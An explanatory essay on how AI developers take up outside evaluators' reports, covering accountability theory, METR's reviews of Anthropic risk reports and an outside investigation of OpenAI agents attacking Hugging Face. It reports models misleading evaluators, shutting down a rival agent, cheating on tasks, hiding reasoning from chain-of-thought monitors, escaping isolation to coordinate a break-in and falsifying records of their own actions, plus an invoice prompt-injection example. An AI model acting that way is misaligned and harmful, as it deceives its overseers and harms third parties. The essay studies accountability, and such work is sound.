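# When a Monitored Organisation Takes Up Its Monitors' Reports: Effects on Its Position and on Accountability

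## What it means for a monitored organisation to absorb a report

Someone usually monitors an organisation whose work can harm other people. Inspectors sample the water below a factory, accountants examine a bank's books, and security researchers look for flaws in other people's software. When one of them finds a problem, they very often report it first to the organisation itself, which has the records, the engineers and the power to change what it does. The organisation may fix the problem, or it may quote the favourable parts of the report to its customers and ignore the rest.

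The monitored party is the organisation being watched, and the monitor is whoever watches it and reports on it. Uptake means that the monitored party receives a report and uses it for any purpose. Outside pressure is what the monitored party expects to lose through the law, customers, investors or the public if it does not change. Some uptake relieves that pressure but changes little else, while some makes the monitored party more accountable for its conduct than it would otherwise be. The two can look the same from outside because in both cases the monitored party thanks the monitor and announces an improvement.

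### Who watches AI companies

In artificial intelligence (AI), the monitored parties are developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train large AI models and sell access to them. Developers test their own models before release. There is also a small field of outside evaluators, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, though some assess a company's safety procedures instead. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit evaluator, tests what models can do and reviews developers' own accounts of the dangers. SecureBio, another nonprofit, concentrates on biology.

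Governments monitor AI companies in two ways. Several, including Britain, Singapore and Kenya, have set up AI safety institutes, whose researchers test models but generally cannot punish anyone. Regulators can issue orders and fines, but only where they have a law to enforce. They have had little to enforce on outside evaluation, because no law required it and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it, as NPR reported in September 2026. People with no official role also find problems, since employees see things that no visitor will and members of the public run into faults by using the product.

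The newest arrangement comes from the White House. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

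Nearly all outside evaluators depend on the developer for something, usually access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes developers granting access to non-public information through one-off contracts. The terms are rarely public, and they let the developer influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. SecureBio disclosed that it got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than agreed, although by the evaluators' own standard a proper evaluation often needs at least twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them because of this free use and its work on unreleased models.

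How much this dependence matters is debatable, but it is not limited to nonprofits in rich countries. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent when the evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They looked at twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never got beyond partial independence.

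### Accountability, and how it fails

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union bodies were accountable to anyone, and the usual loose sense of the word, roughly good behaviour by the powerful, gave him nothing he could check.

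Under this definition, a company can publish a great deal and still be accountable to nobody. Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition for accountability, because an account released to the public is not necessarily scrutinised by any particular forum. He also requires that the actor could face consequences, whereas some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient. Someone must be able to impose a penalty, even if no one does, because otherwise the actor is merely passing on information as it pleases.

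The forum does not have to impose penalties itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. METR cannot fine anyone, but its reports could still form part of an accountability arrangement if a legislature or a large customer reads them and can penalise the company for what they contain. Bovens also allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, and gives voluntary audits as an example. Being voluntary therefore does not disqualify the December pledges under his test, but they would fail it if the companies stayed free to give whatever account they liked, or if a bad audit could have no consequences for them.

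Co-optation, in the sense that matters for reports, goes back to the sociologist Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government electricity agency that explicitly aimed to involve local people in its decisions. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) recounts how organised interests pressed the agency, which took them into its leadership structure, and how its original goals then gave way. Selznick concluded that organisations tend to share real power with outsiders informally, because yielding to pressure looks illegitimate. When they want legitimacy, they bring outsiders in formally, with public titles and duties but "without an actual transfer of power".

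In Selznick's own case, then, the outsiders changed the agency. Critics of AI evaluation fear something close to the reverse, formal co-optation. Applied to reports, co-optation means taking up a report in a way that turns it or its author to the monitored party's advantage and lowers outside pressure. A company might, for example, put a critic on an advisory panel with no vote and mention the panel whenever a legislator calls. That would co-opt the critic even if the critic gave good advice and the company followed some of it.

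Suppression is blunter than co-optation, because the monitored party stops someone from making or publishing a report, whether by withdrawing access, by contract, by dismissal or by lawsuit. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. A co-opted report, by contrast, still circulates, often with the company's approval. The threat of suppression can have the same effect as co-optation, since an evaluator who needs access to next year's model has a reason to be lenient about this year's, even if the company never asks.

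Audit washing means using an audit to lend credibility to a system that the audit does not show to be sound. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) found that it can happen without anybody lying. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines the software that US crime laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA is present in a crime scene sample. A laboratory has to validate the software before using it in casework, and a published standard, ASB 018, sets out how. The researchers concluded that all five publicly available validation reports they examined could count as compliant. But the standard's drafters had expected laboratories to look for failures and restrict the software's use accordingly. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures, set no such restrictions, and left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims.

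That matters because a judge is the kind of forum Bovens had in mind. Federal courts have excluded results from this kind of software when a sample fell outside the range the laboratory had validated, and one court counted compliance with the standards in favour of admitting the evidence. Jin and colleagues showed that a laboratory could comply with the standard and still leave a judge little basis for knowing when to distrust the result. Their sample of five reports is small, and they did not show that the software gave wrong answers.

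### Two opposed claims

The case against uptake starts with the benefits to the monitored organisation. Skilled outsiders find faults in its product, often for little or no money. A ruler may welcome citizens' complaints for a similar reason, as a free source of information about local officials. The organisation also gains a better reputation, a benefit the industry acknowledges fairly openly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside evaluations as a source of additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how well the safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, wrote that outside assessments may help to build confidence in safety claims. There is nothing wrong with evidence for a true claim, but the worry is that a customer or a senator will hear "independently tested" and be reassured,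 whatever the testers found.

Another worry is that testers will become more lenient. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that auditors want to keep large clients, which may bias their reviews upward, but that clients also prefer auditors with a high reputation, which gives auditors a reason to stay strict. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for cases where an evaluator's dependence on revenue from the companies it evaluates erodes the value of its information. It cites the precedent of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. In a simulation of the same effect, one developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while its own spending on safety fell slightly. The modellers assumed no delay between testing and publication,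 which maximises the effect, so the result is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. Evaluators are aware of the risk, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, includes demands for full editorial control and a ban on any payment that depends on the findings.

The opposite claim is that a report changes nothing unless the party able to fix the fault takes it up. When only the developer can retrain a faulty model or change its filters, a regulator can at most order the work, and a newspaper can at most embarrass the company into it. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can feed a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides whether to release a model. That cycle needs a developer who reads the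 results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company let METR in because some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A monitor who avoids the company altogether will be independent but will probably know less.

These claims conflict less than their supporters tend to think. A developer can respond to a report by repairing a fault, and in doing so improve its reputation and ease the pressure for legislation. The disagreement is mainly about what that pressure would otherwise have achieved. Someone who expects a strong law next year if the companies look bad enough will count every well-handled repair as a loss, while someone who expects no law will welcome it. Evidence can usually establish what the company did, but seldom what the legislature would have done without the report.

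### One finding, four routes

Suppose a tester at a small nonprofit examines an AI agent that businesses use to pay their bills. An AI agent is a model that acts on its user's behalf. She finds that a supplier can hide a line of text in an invoice telling the agent to send the money to a different account, and that the agent obeys in 31 of 100 trials. The developer claims on its website that the agent ignores such instructions. She therefore has both a fault and a false statement to report, and the developer may respond to them differently.

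She can write privately to the developer and nobody else, which leaves the developer nearly every option. Its engineers may retrain the agent thoroughly, or they may block only the phrasing she used and leave the weakness in place. If she signed a non-disclosure agreement to get access, its lawyers can hold her to it. Its marketing staff can truthfully announce that outside experts have tested the agent. Reporting privately also keeps thieves from learning of the weakness while the engineers work. METR's early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude ran on similar terms. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that a non-disclosure agreement covered the work, that METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies, and that nobody should describe the result as an audit.

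If she writes privately to a regulator, the developer can no longer decide who learns of the finding. It hears of the finding when an official asks about it, and must then answer. This comes closest to Bovens's forum, provided that the regulator has a law to apply and staff who can understand the test. The developer can still dispute the numbers, claim trade secrecy or offer a voluntary promise if the regulator closes the case, and the public may never hear of any of it. Meanwhile, the agent keeps paying thieves. The regulator cannot retrain it, and a slow regulator could leave the fault unfixed for longer than the developer would have.

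Security researchers use a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they report a fault privately to the developer and publish it once it is fixed or a set deadline passes. If a researcher gives the developer of an agent ninety days, the developer can repair the agent without public pressure, prepare its statement and ask for more time, but it can no longer bury the problem by waiting. It may still get credit for a quick repair, but only if it makes one. If the repair is incomplete after ninety days, publication may help thieves exploit the fault. The deadline also puts pressure on the developer only if the researcher is free to publish, and a tester whose access comes from a contract with the developer may find that the contract forbids it.

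She can also publish her finding directly, in which case the developer learns of it at the same time as everyone else, including thieves. The developer can rush out a repair, attack her methods, close her account or wait for people to lose interest, but it cannot choose the date or wording of the announcement, or claim later that nobody knew. Customers can switch the agent off that same afternoon, sooner than if she had reported the problem any other way. But the developer may never be held to account, because no particular person has the job of questioning it.

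### Three questions to ask of any case

What the monitored party could have done and what it did are different things, and three questions get at the latter:

1. Did anyone fix the fault?
2. Did the monitored party gain standing or escape pressure?
3. Did anyone able to impose consequences learn of the fault and act?

Whether a fix counts depends on who describes the fault. Blocking one phrasing of the invoice trick fully fixes the fault if the fault was that phrasing, but fixes almost nothing if the fault was that the agent follows instructions it finds in documents. The crime laboratories are an extreme case, because an error that nobody calls a failure leaves no recorded fault to fix.

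A company's standing is harder to observe. Signs that it has risen are the company citing its monitor in public, or a customer or legislator dropping a demand after hearing of a review. A company that has improved deserves a better reputation, so a gain in standing counts against a monitoring arrangement only to the extent that it exceeds what the improvement justifies.

The standard for consequences in this question is stricter than Bovens's, which requires only that they be possible. A regulator whom companies fear may never need to act, so if it knew of a fault and did nothing, its inaction does not show whether accountability failed. But if the tester wrote only to the developer, the regulator may well never have heard of the fault, and in that case there was no real threat of a penalty for it.

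## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. A risk report is a developer's own published assessment of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic's reports deal largely with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and with the chance that AI will speed up AI research faster than anyone can manage. Each time, METR accepted that the risk was low but disputed part of Anthropic's case. If the reviews co-opted METR, Anthropic should have been able to use METR's agreement while the criticism went unnoticed.

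Anthropic invited these reviews. It presented the first report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. According to the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, under the third version of that policy, which underlies the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic is only working towards regular public review by outsiders. Anthropic could stop inviting METR without breaking that policy.

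### The pilot, October 2025

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), estimated the risk that Claude Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It covered routes such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of its successors, and rated the overall risk very low but not negligible.

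For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the report before Anthropic redacted confidential passages, along with a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and sample data from the company's tests. It then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had managed only one such interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

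The checklist turned up an error. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out of the chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked for details, which an outsider with only the public text could not have done, and the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

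METR still had two serious doubts about the argument. It thought Opus 4 could in theory reason towards misaligned ends "instinctually", without writing anything down. It also thought the model might recognise tests (evaluation awareness) and behave better during them. Even so, it agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited and partly because of experience with earlier models. It considered Anthropic's redactions small and justified, and Anthropic changed nothing in the review.

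The published review lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, down from 17 minor and six significant in a previous draft. Anthropic had addressed many of them in its revisions, as one would want, but readers learn the earlier totals from a footnote and mostly have to guess what the missing criticisms were. If METR had left out the footnote and the appendix on its process, Anthropic's report would have looked as if it had been nearly right from the start.

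### One review for each version

METR changed its method in 2026. On 11 February Anthropic sent it a draft report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then published two reviews, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the first covering the February text and the second the March text. Each has an appendix listing the criticisms that METR dropped between the first and the second. In its announcement, METR (2026) told readers to prefer the first because it assessed the report as METR had originally received it.

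This method stops a company from having its reviewer correct a report and then publishing only the corrected version. Anthropic still gets credit for its corrections in the second document, but readers can see what it was willing to defend before anyone objected. The method might also make a company more reluctant to show a reviewer its rough drafts.

For the March reviews, METR again read the unredacted report, along with a draft of the internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Its two main objections appear in both versions. The first was that Anthropic's tests might miss misalignment, because models can recognise artificial scenarios. METR also had its own reasons to worry. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, though its checks on the two models differed.

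METR's second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their minds only after Anthropic followed up. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

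In May, METR repeated the two-document method for one section of Anthropic's wider February 2026 risk report, on whether Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job, and again relied on the survey. This time METR saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in the version that covers the revised text, explains why the answers were weak evidence. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at one in a thousand would have given the same answer. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more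 risk. METR had no reason to think these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries.

It also found a miscount. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five employees who had first given a worrying answer never directly answered the question again. According to METR, the accurate summary was that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. The error was small, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence. Both of METR's March reviews repeat the mistake, saying that all five had changed their answers. METR learned of the error from Anthropic, in correspondence, which is to the company's credit.

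In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It would likely have rejected the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Under the definition of audit washing, this counts in METR's favour, because it refused to lend its credibility to Anthropic's argument even though it agreed with the result.

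The table compares the main judgements across the two pairs of reviews.

| What METR assessed | Review of the original text | Review of the revised text |
|---|---|---|
| March: the argument that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues; METR mostly agrees | No significant issues; METR agrees |
| March: the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests | Significant issues; METR uncertain | Unchanged |
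| March: overall risk very low but not negligible | METR agrees, with significant issues in the reasoning | Unchanged |
| May: how Anthropic presented its evidence | Significant issue (the miscounted answer) | No issue |
| May: whether that evidence is enough | Inadequate | Unchanged |
| May: overall risk very low | METR agrees | Unchanged |

In March, Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as almost the only likely source of misalignment, although earlier stages of training might cause it too. The other was that Anthropic had not given a testable account of which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Several of the minor issues concerned unexplained steps in Anthropic's argument. In May, METR dropped the miscount and one minor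 issue, which was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements the survey had asked about.

The revisions mostly corrected the report's text. In a few days, Anthropic could add a sentence or correct a count, but it could not produce better evidence of what Opus 4.6 was unable to do. Anthropic also did not make some easy changes. The 2025 report's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this condition out in 2026. METR asked Anthropic to restore it and repeated the request in its review of the revised text.

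The May method also had a weakness. METR based the second review on changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further review if the public text differed in a way that mattered. Anthropic therefore got credit for the corrections before it had published them. Anyone who read only the second review would learn that METR had no complaint about how the evidence was presented, and would find the miscount in a footnote and an appendix, so the advice to read the original is important.

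### The August 2026 report and what Anthropic withheld

On 14 August Anthropic published a new risk report covering Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In controlled tests, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent. Anthropic chose the more cautious rating, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower one.

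Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that rating for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

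This agreement is weaker than it sounds. Developers keep making their models more capable, so an argument based on a model's limited ability gets weaker with every release. A customer told in October that the risk is low has no reason to expect the same answer the following spring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this at the start and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing. They had made minor changes after its feedback, but their conclusions had stayed the same. Anthropic did leave examples out of the public version of its own report. These examples made the reviewers think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they told readers so. Reviewers who can say whether withheld evidence is favourable or unfavourable are useful even when nobody else may see it. The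 METR (2026) progress report for June describes a separate test of that monitoring by a researcher working inside the company.

METR published two documents on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The longer document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

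The researchers had data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, though Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, with significant uncertainty, and found no clear bottleneck that would stop it over the next twelve months.

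Readers can check only part of METR's review. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the page, quoted Anthropic's reason and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

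Cotra, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can form their own views. She said this would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. The November assessment fell short of that standard, as METR acknowledged.

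### What Anthropic changed

Some of the reviews' effects on Anthropic are easy to trace. Anthropic revised two reports after METR's criticism and agreed to correct a third. It also investigated its own training because a reviewer had asked a precise question about it.

Anthropic's methods may have changed too, although the cause is harder to establish. In May METR had objected that ruling out full automation of AI research was not enough, because AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) announced an updated threshold for automated AI research. In November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, referred to a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy, which is much closer to METR's concern than the February survey question about replacing a junior researcher. Anthropic may have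 made this change independently, since its models were visibly speeding up its own work.

The rise from "very low" to "low" came two months before the October review, so that review cannot have caused it. METR had not been pushing for the rise either, and had agreed with "very low" in March and May.

METR's deeper criticisms recur from one review to the next. It raised evaluation awareness as a significant issue in October 2025 and as a main objection in March 2026, and in October 2026 its reviewers still doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a worse problem. METR also recommended in the pilot review that Anthropic work on estimating an upper limit for a model's abilities, but in March and May it found that the company was relying on a survey of 16 people. These problems are difficult, and Cotra describes the whole field as lacking settled methods. But Anthropic kept releasing models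 while the objections stood, and because METR agreed with the overall conclusions, the objections never became a reason to stop.

### What the public heard

Anthropic's summary of the 2025 pilot report said the company was also releasing "an independent review by METR". This description is accurate, and the company linked to the unaltered review, but the phrase does not indicate that METR had found three significant issues. METR's own summaries each contain a sentence that begins with agreement, and that sentence would be the natural one to quote.

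Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited the company's openness in its defence. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, in which he lists things Anthropic did for safety at a commercial cost, including its many reports on the risks of AI. He argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build the technology responsibly. He was defending Anthropic's publications in general, and did not offer METR's verdicts as proof that its models were safe.

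Press and blog coverage reported METR's criticisms as well as its reassuring findings. The same blog post headed its item on the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which gives the criticism first. In November the reassuring findings barely appeared. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opened with the doubling in the pace of research and fears of an "intelligence explosion", then turned to the redactions. It left out Anthropic's finding, which METR had endorsed, that the July models posed a low risk. If Anthropic had hoped that METR's involvement would calm people, this review had the opposite effect.

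The redactions drew the sharpest criticism. Mother Jones reported that they especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. It has since updated its policy so that anyone who receives such an offer would have to step aside. None of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time, though METR had acknowledged in May that some had strong social ties to people at AI companies. Although the co-author declined, the offer shows how easily a developer can give its reviewer a personal incentive to be favourable, whether or not it means to.

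Anthropic has a reasonable case for its redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that the withheld evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own AI research. Helping competitors in this way is a serious concern for anyone worried about the pace of AI, because a detailed public account of how Anthropic doubled its rate of progress would help others do the same. METR had also accepted earlier redactions on similar grounds, judging in March that disclosing the five hidden passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

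The argument that competition justifies secrecy applies to most of what an outsider would need to check a claim about research speed. Yet later in November OpenAI published research on the same subject with richer data, and Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. A rival was therefore able to disclose more, though it may have had less to lose by doing so, since a modest speed-up is a less valuable secret than a large one.

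METR cannot settle this by itself, because it can disclose that a redaction exists but cannot overrule it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves), a commentator praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, wished it had redacted less, and urged Congress to subpoena the full report. A subpoena would give the evidence to legislators, who can compel the company to answer questions and write laws in response, without requiring that Anthropic's competitors see the same material.

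## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gave METR access after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, whereas Anthropic asked METR to review Anthropic's predictions of what its own models might do.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, running them as tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. They got into its production systems and took credentials and some private data. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16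 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July immediately led to demands for more information. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted further details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. Within days, members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

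On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. As The Decoder reported, METR wanted investigators to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also read complete transcripts (the records of what each agent did and reasoned), interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what had caused the behaviour. The next day, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on narrower terms.

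### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI did not pay them, in line with METR's usual policy, but it gave them free use of its models to analyse the data. They estimated that this use was worth about $400,000.

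OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the incident. That is a fair question, but the answer was also convenient for OpenAI, which had not designed the test. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

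OpenAI's own conduct was out of scope. The investigators could not assess its safeguards, the extent of the breach, the quality of its internal inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat. They could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The period they examined excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, which began in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

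| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering most of the relevant activity, but only on the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
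| A search of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Out of scope |

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first handed over about 80 transcripts that it had selected. The investigators asked for more and received about 200, and late on the final day they got the full record of the agents' messages. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They then sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything, and offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken substantially longer.

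On their second visit, the investigators took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one about the attack to the agent that wrote it. They found that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts they had, and reported this in their second draft. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the investigators back to see a far more complete set.

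The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, which they found in about 7% of the transcripts. They also learned that a name they had taken for a phase of a project belonged to an agent that was directing much of the work. If OpenAI had stopped after two days, the public would have received a less complete report that relied on transcripts OpenAI had picked. OpenAI did not have to invite the investigators back, but it did so after reading drafts that stated plainly what was missing, and its response to that criticism made the final report better.

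Three people could not read all of this material, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary obscured that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had lied.

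### Redactions and judgement calls

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms of the investigators' work, which it had agreed at the outset to allow. The investigators marked redactions in the text wherever they and OpenAI could agree on wording, and stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Some of the marked redactions concern how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had contained over 100, so the investigators paraphrased others.

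OpenAI commented on several drafts. In response, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They published a dated history of the drafts but not the drafts themselves, so readers cannot tell which findings were more prominent in earlier drafts. METR avoided a similar problem in its paired reviews of Anthropic's reports in March by publishing a judgement on each version.

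The investigators also acknowledged, as outside reviewers seldom do, that concern about future access had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote that they nevertheless stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. Critics of voluntary evaluation predict this pressure towards leniency, and the investigators confirmed that they had felt it. Their admission covers presentation and redactions rather than findings, though fewer people read a finding that gets less emphasis. OpenAI still signed agreements with METR and other evaluators later in the year.

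### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside report, with a summary called *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had read several drafts of the outside report, but the outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis, as OpenAI (2026) had said in July it would.

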